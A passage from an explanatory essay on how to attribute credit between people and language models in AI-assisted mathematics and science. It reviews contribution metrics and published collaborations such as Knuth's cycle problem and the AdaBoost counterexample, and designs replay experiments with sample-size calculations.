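Direct checks suggest that those steps are usually sensible and on topic. Twenty participants each rated how reasonable five imagined replacements were for steps in their own work. More than 85% of the replacements scored at least 3 out of 5, but 3 is the neutral midpoint, and only a little over 60% scored 4 or 5. In another check, imagined workflows were closer in meaning to real human workflows for the same task than to those for other tasks. However, the score depends on the number of imagined steps, which neither check tests. In the ten-step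 example, the score should be 29% if each AI-assisted step would really have taken three steps without AI, and 69% if each would have taken twelve. A better test would have people do a sample of the AI-assisted steps without AI and count how many steps each one takes.

Sometimes the person couldn't have done the step at all. Eleven participants relied on AI a fair amount and still understood their code well, and five of them said they had used it for features they didn't know how to build. The number of steps an average person would take is a poor estimate for them. The same problem arises with a mathematician who could never have proved problem 5, because no number of steps would be correct.

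Padmakumar and colleagues present the score as a measure of reliance and acknowledge that steps may not capture all of a person's effort. The score does not measure credit, since choosing the approach to a proof and reformatting its bibliography could each take one step.

### How much of the text the user's words predict

Another family of measures uses the surprisal of a text, which is −log p(y) if a model gives the text y probability p(y). Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, define the human contribution as the fraction of that surprisal that the user's input x removes:

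φ = 1 − I(y | x)/I(y).

Here I(y) is the surprisal of the text without the input and I(y | x) is its surprisal with the input. If a text has a surprisal of 100 bits without the input and 40 with it, the human contribution is 60%. As expected, the score fell as the user's input was reduced from a whole draft to polish, to a summary, to a title. Human annotators agreed with the score's ranking in 96% of 1,500 pairs, although the researchers used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1.

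The measure gives strange results for hints. Suppose a proof contains 2,000 bits, and the user supplies the three bits that identify which of eight approaches is right. The measure puts the user's contribution at 0.15%, even though those three bits raised the chance of success from 10% to 80%. If the user also asks the model to print a random code of ten letters and digits at the end, the code contains about 52 bits, so the measure gives the user about 17 times as much credit for the code as for the hint.

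Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) showed this on real text in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*. They gave models a title and eight random codes to work into a news article. With one model, these articles scored higher for human contribution than articles it wrote from a summary of the key ideas. With another, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same articles averaged 85% human when scored using the full prompt and 15% when scored using the prompt without the codes.

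Their second objection applies to any method that uses only the transcript. The user's message "try small cases" looks the same whether the user thought of it or pasted it from another model, so such a method must give both cases the same score. If the true human contribution is c higher when the user thought of it, the score is wrong by at least c/2 in one of the cases. A better scoring model can't fix this without separate evidence of where the messages came from.

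*Value Over Language Model* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) uses a more sensible baseline. It compares a document with what a model writes from the task description alone, much as the gain compares a model with its memoryless copy. Software extracts the document's claims, has a model rebuild the document from them, and removes claims until the rebuilt version is no more surprising than the model's unaided one. The score is the fraction of claims removed. A reviewer who finds a flaw in a paper and lets a model write the report would still get credit for finding the flaw, a contribution that a detector of AI-written prose would miss.

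But this method uses only the finished document, and it attributes to the person anything a model wouldn't write from a bare description. In a 60-turn conversation, the model may come up with an idea at turn 40 that it would never have written at turn 1, and the method would wrongly credit that idea to the mathematician.

Researchers can also track ideas from turn to turn. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026) reports that when people and models wrote stories together, a new idea from the person influenced the later text more than an equally new idea from the model. Models tend to take up whatever users give them, including mistakes, as they did in the survival-ranking experiment, so this greater influence doesn't necessarily mean the people had better ideas.

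### Who should get the credit

Nobody has settled how to turn these measures into credit for a published result. Under a causal criterion King proposes, an AI system should get substantive credit if there is evidence that it produced the essential hypothesis, the decisive experiment or proof and the central interpretation, and that the discovery would probably not have happened without it. Who wrote the final paper shouldn't matter. Applying the criterion requires a record of prompts, intermediate ideas, outputs and human interventions, because without one it can be impossible to tell a machine's discovery from a person's idea that a machine reworded.

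The last part of King's criterion is a remove-one test, and in the 80% example both partners pass it. The test can establish that the model deserves some credit, but not how much, and it doesn't specify what would have replaced the missing partner. *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026), a case study of a physicist supervising a programming agent, uses replaceability to argue for crediting the human. The agent did most of the work, measured by time, but any capable agent could have fixed the same bugs, while no agent in the study could have made the physicist's three decisive corrections. The paper concludes that credit should depend on how irreplaceable a contributor is, not on how much work they did. Credit then depends on who else is available. Another physicist or next year's agent might be able to make the same corrections, and this physicist would then get less credit for the same work.

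Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, recommend describing who did what at each of four stages (formulating the problem, solving it, verifying the solution and explaining it) instead of assigning percentage shares. They point out that a percentage has no stable meaning until someone says whether it measures time, text, proof steps, originality or importance, and that these give very different answers. Contributions also build on one another, as when a person's reduction makes a model's lemma possible and the lemma makes the rest of the person's proof possible. Tian and Narayanan also recommend naming, where possible, the particular lemma or construction that came from the AI, since a short lemma may have removed the main obstacle.

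In their scheme, the mathematician's day would count as a human-formulated problem, an interactive solution, and verification by the author. This description is accurate and useful, but it would be the same if the model had thought of trying small cases, so the mathematician would have to add a sentence about where that idea came from.

*LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for journals, in which authors would report how much AI was involved in each standard research role and how autonomously it worked, without listing the AI as an author. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), by contrast, imagines software that reads the record of a discovery, computes fractional credit and pays out royalties automatically. Such software would still need a rule for dividing credit for the 65 points that neither partner could have reached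 alone, which a record of who wrote what doesn't provide.

A third position shifts attention away from the solving. Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues (2026), in *AI Discovery in Combinatorics*, collected 29 open problems and wrote software that lets models explore the mathematical objects involved and test their ideas. OpenAI's internal models returned proposed solutions to 21 of the problems, and the researchers consider 10 of them genuine. The text was so poorly written that understanding it took substantial work. They distinguish three kinds of contribution:

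- choosing the problems, building the software and running the models
- training the AI, which the company did
- digesting the solutions, which means understanding them, rewriting them, tracing their ideas to earlier work and explaining them to others

They think mathematicians should give increasing weight to the first and third. Their paper is a contribution of the first kind, so they have an interest in this view, but the argument for it is reasonable. As solving gets easier, good questions and people who understand the answers become scarcer. The model isn't on the list, and credit for its work goes to the company that trained it.

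These proposals all depend on honest reporting. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that no rule requiring proof of human contribution can be enforced, and that penalising people who disclose AI use will only teach them to hide it. Even honest reporters may be biased. Sharma and colleagues cite a survey in which knowledge workers consistently gave an AI less credit than a human partner for an equivalent contribution.

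### Contribution, merit and responsibility

Part of the disagreement comes from using the word "credit" for three things. Causal contribution is the difference someone or something made to the result. Merit is what deserves praise, such as originality, skill or care. Responsibility means having to answer for the result if it is wrong.

Causal contribution, originality, recognition and accountability can differ even within a single afternoon's work. The mathematician's remark about small cases may have made a large causal contribution, but it deserves little credit for originality because it is standard advice. Suppose the mathematician then spends three hours checking the proof of problem 5 and finds no mistakes. The proof would have been just as correct without the check, so a remove-one test gives those hours no causal contribution to its correctness. Most mathematicians would still think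 the work deserves recognition. If the proof turns out to have a gap, its readers will expect the mathematician to answer for it, even if the model wrote every line.

For this reason, King separates credit from legal responsibility, and notes that publishers generally exclude AI systems from authorship because software can't be held accountable. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) adds that a person can take real responsibility for a claim only if they have enough access to the reasons behind it to justify and defend it. The paper argues that a model can't meet this condition because it can't understand or defend its claims. This is the more debatable of its two grounds, since current models often defend a proof quite well when a reader questions a step. The other ground is that a model isn't the kind of agent that can bear responsibility, which doesn't depend on how capable the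 model is.

The condition also rules out a mathematician who publishes a proof they can't follow. Tian and Narayanan allow a partial exception when authors can't check every step of a long proof themselves but use a proof assistant, a program that verifies formal proofs. The mathematician could then vouch for the theorem without being able to explain why it is true, but would still have to check that the formal statement the program verified is the theorem stated in the paper.

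## Published collaborations examined

Several researchers have published detailed records of their work with language models. Readers can examine these much as they would the mathematician's transcript, by asking what the person supplied, what the model produced and what changed along the way. Most of these records lack the run that would explain the later success.

### A black hole and a warm-up problem

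The physicist Alexandru Lupsasca tested GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, on a result he had recently derived himself. His account is one of the case studies collected by Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. It concerns an equation for unchanging waves around a rotating black hole,

∂ᵣ[Δ ∂ᵣψ] + ∂ₓ[(1 − x²) ∂ₓψ] = 0, with Δ = r² − 2Mr + a²,

where r is the distance from the black hole, x is the cosine of the angle from its axis, M is its mass and a describes its spin. Lupsasca asked for the equation's Lie point symmetries, which are continuous changes of variables that turn solutions into other solutions. He had found three nontrivial ones, and they help to explain why black holes don't deform under a steady tidal pull.

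After five minutes, the model answered that there were no such symmetries. Lupsasca opened a new conversation and first asked about the same equation in flat space, where M and a are zero. The model took ten minutes and got it right. He then repeated his original question word for word, and after 18 minutes the model gave all three symmetries correctly.

Lupsasca supplied the equation, the warm-up and the knowledge that the first answer was wrong. A physicist working on an open problem might have accepted that answer, "no symmetries", and stopped. The model produced both sets of formulas. The only known difference between the failed attempt and the successful one is the solved warm-up in the context, and Lupsasca concludes that "scaffolding mattered."

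The warm-up gave away more than its simplicity suggests. Define

ρ = √(Δ(1 − x²)) and z = (r − M)x,

and the black-hole equation becomes the flat-space equation exactly. The three symmetries in the model's final answer are the three from the warm-up, rewritten in terms of r and x. So by the time Lupsasca repeated his question, the context contained the answer in other coordinates, and the model needed only the right change of variables, which is a standard one for rotating black holes. Lupsasca mentions a coordinate map as one of the ways the model may have reached its answer.

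At least three explanations fit this record. The model may have worked out how to calculate symmetries in the warm-up, then applied the same method to the harder equation. The warm-up may instead have been a cue, showing that equations of this family have three symmetries of a certain form and so ruling out "none" as an answer. Or the second attempt at the black-hole question may have been luckier than the first. If the model solves that question half the time without help, a failure followed by a success will occur in a quarter of paired attempts.

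Lupsasca argues convincingly that the formulas are too structured to be a lucky guess. But the success could still have been partly luck, because a model that can do the calculation without guessing might give up too early in half of its attempts.

Three further sets of runs with GPT-5 Pro would help to separate the explanations. The table gives the result that each explanation predicts.

| What the model receives | Transferred method | Cue to the answer | Luckier attempt |
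|---|---|---|---|
| The black-hole question alone | Rarely succeeds | Rarely succeeds | Often succeeds |
| A warm-up in which the same method shows that there are no such symmetries, then the question | Often succeeds | Rarely succeeds | Often succeeds |
| The remark that three nontrivial symmetries exist, then the question | Rarely succeeds | Often succeeds | Often succeeds |

The published record contains one run of the first kind and none of the others. Even if the transferred method clearly won, that would not show whether the model had learned a strategy, because a change of coordinates turns one equation into the other. A fair transfer problem would use an equation that no change of coordinates reduces to the flat-space case.

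OpenAI's *How Alex Lupsasca learned to trust AI for real physics* (2026), published ten weeks after the paper, profiles Lupsasca, who had by then joined the company. In the profile's account, he gave the equation to GPT-5 Pro "with minimal guidance", and it returned the symmetries after about 18 minutes. The profile omits the failed attempt and the warm-up.

Nothing in that sentence is plainly false, but someone who reads only the profile will think the model succeeded on its first and only attempt, and will have no reason to ask what the warm-up did. The warm-up was a single short question, and the paper uses the phrase "minimal domain scaffolding". The figure of 18 minutes is correct for the last of the three replies, which together took 34 minutes.

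### Thirty-one explorations in an hour

In a much longer record, the model kept the notes. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had spent several weeks on a problem about a network of m³ points, each labelled with three numbers from 0 to m − 1. Three one-way arrows leave each point, and each raises a different one of the numbers by 1, with m − 1 going back to 0. The task is to find a rule, for every m above 2, that divides the arrows into three closed tours that each visit every point once. Knuth (2026) reports in *Claude's Cycles* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found a rule that works for odd m.

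Knuth had solved the case m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for m from 4 to 16. Stappers then gave the problem to Claude in Knuth's exact words. Knuth had asked for a general construction, so Claude never had to decide whether to look for one or to prove that none exists. Stappers also required Claude to record the result of every program it ran in plan.md before starting the next exploration.

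Claude changed its description of the problem several times over the next hour. It first treated the task as choosing which tour gets which arrow at each point, and found that simple formulas for this choice didn't work. At exploration 15, it sorted the points into layers by the remainder of i + j + k after division by m, so that every arrow leads from one layer to the next. Random search using these layers then found solutions for particular values of m, but no general pattern. After exploration 25, Claude wrote that search could not give a general construction and added, "Need pure math."

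Claude next tried to build one tour and rotate it to get the other two. This nearly worked at exploration 27, but at exploration 29 Claude found that it couldn't be repaired. At exploration 30, Claude went back to a solution that random search had found at exploration 20 and noticed that the choice within each layer depended on only one coordinate. At exploration 31, it turned this into a program that worked for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Stappers checked the program for every odd m up to 101, and Knuth wrote the proof.

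Later explorations therefore did use earlier ones. The final construction uses the layers from exploration 15 and the solution from exploration 20, and a memoryless copy of Claude would have had neither at exploration 30. But these were partial results about one problem, so reusing them is in-context learning but not necessarily strategy learning. The most strategic sentence in Claude's notes, about needing pure mathematics, was only half right, because the breakthrough came from looking closely at something search had already found.

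Some luck may also have played a part. Knuth counted 4,554 solutions for m = 3 and showed that 760 of them, about one in six, extend to all odd m by a construction like Claude's. A fresh session that found a different small solution might have had nothing to generalise, or might have finished sooner.

The contribution of the plan.md routine is harder to determine. It may have preserved the result of exploration 20 until Claude needed it, or made Claude state a conclusion after each failure. It may have done very little, since an hour's work could have stayed in the context anyway. But Stappers had to restart Claude when it stopped on random errors, and some earlier search results were lost, so the file could have been the only record of others. Running Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly on the same problem, with and without the instruction about plan.md, would measure the routine's overall effect.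 Deleting exploration 20 from both the file and the context before exploration 30 would test whether Claude could have managed without it.

Claude did not make the routine a habit. Stappers had to remind it to document its progress after every two or three programs, so the record-keeping did not meet the condition that an improvement must continue after the user stops helping.

The even values of m came closest to a transfer problem, and Claude did badly on them. Stappers asked it to continue after the odd case, and it eventually got stuck and could no longer write and run its own programs correctly. This failure is as difficult to interpret as the earlier success, because the even case is harder and long contexts can hurt performance. To help interpret it, Stappers would have needed to give the even case to a fresh copy of Claude at the same moment.

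Stappers returned to the even case a few days later. Claude worked for about four hours, with much of its effort going into speeding up the search. Progress improved after Stappers suggested a solver from Google's open-source tools, which found solutions for individual values of m within seconds. His suggestion contained no mathematics about the problem, but it changed what Claude could do in an afternoon. Other people then settled the even case with other models. One of them, Ho Boon Suan, obtained a construction from GPT-5.3-Codex and a 14-page proof from GPT-5.4 Pro, and did not have to edit the proof.

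### Whether to prove or disprove

The wording of Knuth's problem settled what kind of answer to look for, but in a collaboration on AdaBoost, working that out took much of the effort. AdaBoost trains a classifier in rounds, each time giving more weight to the examples that the latest simple rule got wrong. In 2012, three researchers asked whether these weights always settle into a repeating cycle if the method picks the best available rule each time. *AdaBoost Does Not Always Cycle* (Wang, 2026) gives a counterexample, which came mostly from GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

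The first solution took about two weeks. The 46 saved conversations with GPT-5.4 Pro contain 133 prompts, and the model spent 64 hours replying. Wang began by giving the bare problem to several models. When GPT stopped at a partial result, Wang often told it to keep pushing for a complete resolution. After about ten failures, Wang had Claude summarise the attempts and suggest directions, then gave the summaries to GPT.

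Claude's fifth summary listed four directions for proving that the weights cycle. GPT's reply contained no proof, but it contained the idea that eventually worked. The idea was to put two small learning problems side by side, so that AdaBoost always works on whichever one currently offers the better rule. If each problem approaches its own cycle at its own rate, and the logarithms of the two rates have an irrational ratio, the order in which AdaBoost switches between the problems never repeats. GPT wrote that a single example of this kind would disprove the conjecture.

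In its next summary, Claude described two approaches, a disproof by such an example and a proof that none exists, and gave a reason to favour the disproof. GPT still tried the proof several times first. It then attempted the disproof, failed several more times, and produced a construction that became the basis of the final one.

Wang lists an explicit instruction to pursue a disproof among the human contributions. Such an instruction may carry only one bit, but its effect can be very large, because every attempt to prove a false statement will fail. According to Wang, GPT became far more autonomous once it had settled on a counterexample, and quickly reached the final structure. Wang concludes that the model can attack a problem from many angles but has trouble switching from a proof to a disproof.

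The printed transcripts complicate this account. At the end of the prompt that introduced the two paths, the human side added a request for GPT to pursue whichever direction it found most tractable. The explicit instruction may have come in another message. Either way, GPT's reply and then Claude's summary had already mentioned the possibility of a disproof, so the human seems to have chosen between options the models had supplied.

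The transcripts also show that later attempts drew on earlier ones. One failed counterexample begins by citing "the reduction in your item 8", and item 8 was Claude's summary of GPT's own idea. Wang carried much of what GPT learned about the problem from one conversation to the next by copying text, and also decided which attempts to continue.

To find out how much the instruction helped, Wang could give GPT-5.4 Pro the original problem in many fresh conversations and add only "find a counterexample". If that often works, the summaries were largely unnecessary. A second set of conversations would include the summary with the two-problem idea but no advice about direction, and a third would include both. If the model succeeded only in the third set, that would mean it needed both the accumulated notes and the choice of direction. Wang reports no such controlled comparison, and says that one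 project can't establish how models and humans compare.

After the discovery, Wang had both models criticise the solution in fresh conversations. People still found gaps that the models had missed, and reviewing the argument took longer than producing it. This checking is essential to the published theorem, but it came too late to explain how GPT found the construction.

### Planned help and withheld help

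Wang decided how to intervene as the work went on, while Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose their interventions more systematically in *AI Mathematician as a Partner in Advancing Mathematical Discovery*. Their system, AIM, runs language models in three roles, to propose, check and repair lemmas, and stores those that pass the check. They gave it a problem from homogenization theory, which uses a simpler, averaged equation to describe a material with fine internal structure. The material was an elastic solid containing many tiny pockets of fluid. They wanted the equation that holds as the size ε of the pockets shrinks to zero, and a bound on the error of using it.

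AIM had failed to solve the whole problem, although its partial results were useful. The researchers divided the problem into six parts and decided which ones to leave to AIM.

| Part of the proof | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Separating the equations into a fine and a coarse scale | Humans |
| Deriving the equation for one cell and the averaged equation | Humans |
| Showing that the averaged equation has exactly one solution | AIM, with details refined by humans |
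| Proving a basic stability property called ellipticity | AIM, nearly complete; humans also derived it |
| Bounding the error | AIM's approach, adjusted and broken down further by humans |
| Showing that solutions for one cell are smooth enough | AIM, after humans supplied theory |

The result was a proof of nearly 17 pages that the error is at most a constant times ε^(1/2). The first two parts were routine for a specialist, but AIM kept making mistakes in them, so the researchers did them by hand. The final success is therefore not evidence that AIM overcame this weakness.

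The last part of the proof is the closest to a before-and-after comparison. AIM had relied on the smoothness property without proving it, and failed when the researchers asked for a proof. It then succeeded using Schauder theory, one of several mathematical tools they suggested. Their overview makes this help sound smaller than it was, as did the short description of Lupsasca's warm-up. It says that they provided only the definitions of these tools, "without procedural hints or proof outlines", but the prompts printed later in the paper contain a definition and several lemmas tailored to this system of equations. One prompt also includes steps of a derivation and a note that it embodies the logic of the argument.

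Liu and colleagues also print AIM's replies with and without guidance. Without guidance, AIM used an inaccurate expression for the error and gave too little detail. After the researchers supplied a better expression, with its smoothing and cut-off functions already defined, the derivation became more reasonable. This shows that AIM could use the expression, but the researchers had changed the question as well as the guidance.

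Two other details weaken the comparison between AIM alone and AIM with help. In the preliminary experiments, the prompts already named the standard sequence of steps and the form of the expected bound. The researchers also ran identical problems repeatedly and kept the most complete proofs for further work. To attribute the difference to the added theory, they would need to give AIM the same number of attempts at each part without it and judge them in the same way. Testing AIM on a new homogenization problem would then show whether anything it had stored was useful beyond this proof.

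The human collaborator learned something. The researchers say AIM's failure to prove the smoothness property helped their expert see how difficult that step was. The expert then chose better tools, and AIM's next attempts improved. In a record of AIM's outputs alone, this improvement could look like learning by the system.

Antonio and Pablo Acuaviva took the opposite approach, giving the model problems and leaving it to work on them. The problems came from Banach space theory, the study of certain infinite-dimensional spaces in which vectors have lengths. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, 2026) presents proofs of five results that specialists had wanted. The specialists Tomasz Kania and Kevin Beanland each proposed two of the problems, and Antonio Acuaviva proposed the fifth, though he thought success unlikely. The system consisted of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and programming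 agents that could work with files.

People chose the problems, the model searched for proofs, and people checked and edited its output. No mathematician supplied the next lemma or decided how to use a partial result. For four of the problems, the original outputs were essentially correct, and most of the editing concerned presentation. The output for the fifth had the right structure and most of the technical content, but some parts were only sketched, so the authors reorganised it and completed the written argument. They put the original outputs on a website, where readers can compare them with the published proofs.

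Because the human mathematics came after the search, this arrangement excludes most of the help in the other cases, but not filtering. The authors chose which outputs to promote, and their problem-by-problem account of where the proofs came from omits the number of attempts before each one. They could also return to a problem, and partial outputs could inform later attempts. Comparing those later attempts with the same number of fresh ones would show whether the model's earlier work helped it or it just had more chances.

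The authors also warn, as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* does, that penalising disclosure will lead people to hide such information. They argue that a theorem's value should depend on its content, but its authors should still disclose how they found it. Disclosure is useful to someone trying to identify what a model learned, regardless of how it affects credit. A general statement that a model "assisted" is too vague for this purpose, and the disclosure would have to include the failed attempts, the prompts and the notes carried from one attempt to the next.

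### Failure is weak evidence of inability

Where comparisons are missing, we can no longer safely assume that the person made the difference just because the problem was hard and the model failed at first. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, addresses the problem of deciding whether a set of simple logical conditions can all hold at once. Many computer scientists had believed that solving it must take exponential time, a conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the algorithm refutes. An internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm with no human input. A model that can do this doesn't necessarily need a person to supply the decisive idea in an easier problem.

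But the result also doesn't show what GPT-5 Pro could do in 2025 with Lupsasca's equation, or what AIM could do with the models it used, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Bubeck and colleagues describe a case where the difference between model versions is visible, involving gradient descent, a standard method for minimising a function step by step. The first version of a paper proved that a certain curve has a desirable shape for step sizes up to 1/L, where L limits how quickly the function's slope can change. Sébastien Bubeck gave that version to GPT-5 Pro and asked for an improvement, and the model raised the bound to 1.5/L. The best possible bound is 1.75/L, which OpenAI's internal models, which could reason for hours, derived without seeing the paper.

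GPT-5 Pro may have needed the paper in its context, but the internal models didn't. The memoryless copy in each of these cases therefore has to be the same version of the model, with the same tools and the same time to reason. A newer model is also a poor substitute because Lupsasca's formulas, Claude's construction and the AdaBoost counterexample are now public, and a model trained since then might solve the problem on its first attempt because the answer was in its training data.

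## Testing a real collaboration by replaying it

The mathematician can still run the replays that most of those published records lack, because the conversation is only a day old and the company still serves the same model. A replay runs the model many times from the saved transcript, sometimes intact and sometimes edited. The results indicate how much the mathematician's hints and the model's own earlier work each contributed.

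Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames an agent's failure on something in its history should support the claim with runs of this kind, in which only the history changes. Claims that attribute an agent's success to its history should meet the same standard.

### Preparing the replay

The mathematician starts by saving everything the model could read: all 60 turns, the standing instructions, any notes or summaries the software loaded, and the files and programs the model used. The log should also include discarded branches, such as the first reply to problem 4, because without them nobody can count the attempts. As *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out, the record a provider keeps determines which effects anyone can estimate later. The mathematician also writes down the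 exact model version and settings, since a product name can refer to different weights from one month to the next.

A saved state can leave out something important without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools failed at random, then continued each state from five identical copies, with a fixed program choosing the actions. The five copies always matched one another. But when tools failed 20% of the time, the copies differed from the original run in 20 of the 24 states, because the saved file didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, the copies matched the original run in all 24 states.

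In the mathematician's case, the missing piece might be a memory file or reasoning that the product hides. They can check by asking a test question 20 times in the original chat, returning to the same point each time, and 20 times from the saved copy. If the chat gives 14 right answers and the copy gives 5, the copy is incomplete. Even a complete copy can't be expected to reproduce the exact wording. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests to a model on another company's servers, none of the four replies they could compare came back the same.

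Next, the mathematician has to finalize the transfer problems before seeing any results. Ideally, the writer is a colleague who knows the advice about small cases but hasn't read the proofs. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) describe a useful way to check such problems. They had a model rewrite thousands of maths problems with different numbers or a different story, then solve each new version in a fresh context, and they kept a version only if the two answers matched. They also had a small student model try each version 16 times before any lesson, and rejected versions it solved more than three quarters of the time.

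The mathematician should likewise drop problems that a memoryless copy nearly always solves. But the baseline then needs new runs, because some problems will have stayed in the set only because the copy happened to fail them the first time. The rewritten problems are also too close to the originals to test a strategy. In one pair, the task is to find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085 and then of 34,034, which tests whether the student can repeat a method on new numbers.

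Finally, an assistant removes giveaways such as "as we saw in problem 2" from the answers, and somebody who doesn't know which version of the transcript produced each one grades them all in random order. Grading is much quicker if each problem has a single numerical answer. A model could grade longer proofs, but Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) used one to grade business documents in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* and warn that its marks were sensitive to length. A context full of long proofs may well lead to longer answers, so using a grader sensitive to length could produce a false effect. As a check, trained people in that study graded 96 of the documents without knowing which group had written each one, and the mathematician could have a sample of proofs graded the same way.

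### Four versions of the transcript

The main experiment uses four versions of the conversation. Each contains the five problem statements in their original order and ends with a transfer problem, which the mathematician poses without comment. Each version either keeps the mathematician's hints and corrections or replaces them with neutral messages, and either keeps the model's earlier replies or replaces them with a short placeholder. Each run uses only one transfer problem, so the model can't learn from one test question how to answer the next. If the model runs a program during a replay, the program must actually execute. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) requires this because an invented output would change a second variable along with the one being tested.

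Suppose the model solves the following shares of transfer problems. These results are invented.

| | Model's own work absent | Model's own work present |
|---|---|---|
| Hints absent | 20% | 28% |
| Hints present | 50% | 62% |

The model's own work adds 8 percentage points without the hints (28 − 20) and 12 with them (62 − 50), an average of 10. The hints add 30 points without the model's work (50 − 20) and 34 with it (62 − 28), an average of 32. The interaction is 4 points (12 − 8), which is how much the gain from both together exceeds the sum of the gains from each alone. With only two contributors, the two averages are also the Shapley values of the total gain of 42 points.

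The mathematician gives no help with the transfer problem in any version, so a rise from 20% to 62% would be strategy learning if the controls rule out other explanations. Most of it would be learning from instruction, since the hints alone account for 30 of the 42 points. The 8 points from the model's work alone are the closest estimate of what it discovered, though even they may include the mathematician's ideas. On these numbers, the mathematician was right to tell the colleague that the model had learned something, but would be wrong to add that it found the method itself.

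The design doesn't measure how much the hints improved the proofs of problems 3 to 5 in the original collaboration. To measure that, the mathematician would replay each of those problems from its start, with and without the help that followed.

### How many runs

A replay has to compare new runs with other new runs. The original day is a poor baseline because the mathematician chose to study it after it had gone well. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) starts with a rerun in which nothing is changed, which shows how much outcomes vary anyway. They vary even when the randomness in a model's replies is set to its minimum. Li and colleagues, who replaced models' replies with "Acknowledged", repeated 60 of their edits three times at that setting, and in 17 cases the direction of the effect varied between repeats.

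The number of runs needed in each condition to tell a success rate p₁ from a success rate p₂ is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from a 5% significance level, which means accepting a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For 20% against 28%,

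n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.2016) / 0.0064 ≈ 443,

or about 440 independent runs per condition. The same reasoning gives the other comparisons.

| Effect to detect | Runs per condition |
|---|---|
| Hints without own work (20% against 50%) | 36 |
| Average effect of own work (10 points, using all four versions) | 170 |
| Own work without hints (20% against 28%) | 440 |
| Interaction (4 points) | 4,150 |

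The mathematician can detect the effect of the hints in an evening. With 440 runs per condition, or 1,760 in total, they can also detect what the model's own work adds. If the transcript is 200,000 tokens long, the model would have to read up to 350 million tokens across those runs. Even then, they could not reliably detect the interaction, because its standard error would be 4.4 points and a measured interaction of 4 points could easily be chance.

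Whether the runs count as independent depends on the claim. Twenty transfer problems with 22 runs each give 440 runs, which are enough for a claim about those twenty problems. A claim about problems in general is less certain because it also depends on which problems were chosen. If the effect of own work varies between problems with a standard deviation of 20 points, using only twenty problems adds a standard error of 4.5 points, however often the model tries each one. Spreading the same 440 runs over 110 problems, with four runs each, reduces that standard error to 1.9 points.

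### Controls

Every version gets the same number of attempts at each transfer problem, the same tools, and the same time to reason. One attempt is simplest because nobody has to choose between replies.

The messages that replace the hints must not be hints themselves. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) ranks help on eight levels, the lowest being acknowledgement and encouragement with no new content. "Thanks, please go on" fits that level if it follows right and wrong steps alike.

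An unrelated transcript of equal length, such as a discussion between the same mathematician and model about organising a conference, can be used to measure the effect of any long conversation. If it raises success on the transfer problems from 20% to 27%, the 28% achieved with the model's own work is only one point better. If it lowers success to 12%, perhaps because long contexts distract the model, then the model's own work contributed more than the 8-point rise from 20% to 28% suggests.

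A second user, who doesn't know the solutions, then works through the five problems live with a fresh copy of the model. Like the questioners who didn't know the number on Clever Hans's card, this user can't give away an answer by accident. If the model does just as well on the transfer problems afterwards, its success didn't depend on the mathematician's knowledge of the solutions. A worse result is harder to interpret because the second user may write less clearly, so it would be better to have several users who know the solutions and several who don't. This control tests only for leaked answers, not for good general advice, since any trained mathematician might suggest small cases without knowing the solutions.

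### Withdrawing help gradually

A test without any help can miss real progress, because a model that still fails alone may need far less help than before. Teachers allow for this by fading, which means withdrawing help gradually as the learner improves. The idea is usually traced to *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976), which describes a tutor taking control of the parts of a task that a child can't yet manage, so that the child can concentrate on the rest. Alison, an online course provider, compares this help to the wooden frame that holds up an arch until it can stand alone. A review, *Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction* (2010), names fading as one of three characteristics of scaffolding, along with fitting the help to the learner and handing over responsibility. The 1976 paper was descriptive, as Hendrick points out in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*,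 so it is more a source for the idea than evidence that fading works.

Graduated prompts adapt fading to measure how much help a learner needs. The tester prepares a fixed series of hints, from vague to explicit, gives the next one only when the learner fails, and records how many the learner needed. The mathematician could do this on the transfer problems, testing both the model with the saved conversation and a memoryless copy. If the copy needed four hints on average and the model with the conversation needed two, the model would have become less dependent on help, even if neither solved many problems alone.

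*Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback* (Le, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) automated a version of this for 440 faulty programs. The hints have six levels, from a bare symptom ("the output is larger than expected") to the direction a repair should take. The next hint is one level weaker after a success and one level stronger after a failure.

Each hint also gives the model another attempt, so a count of hints needs a control with retries only. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repaired 53% of the programs before any feedback, 95% with hints, and 79% with the same number of turns but no hints. Roughly 60% of its improvement therefore didn't depend on hints. Qwen3 Coder repaired 36% before feedback, 91% with hints, and 58% with retries only, so 40% of its improvement didn't depend on hints.

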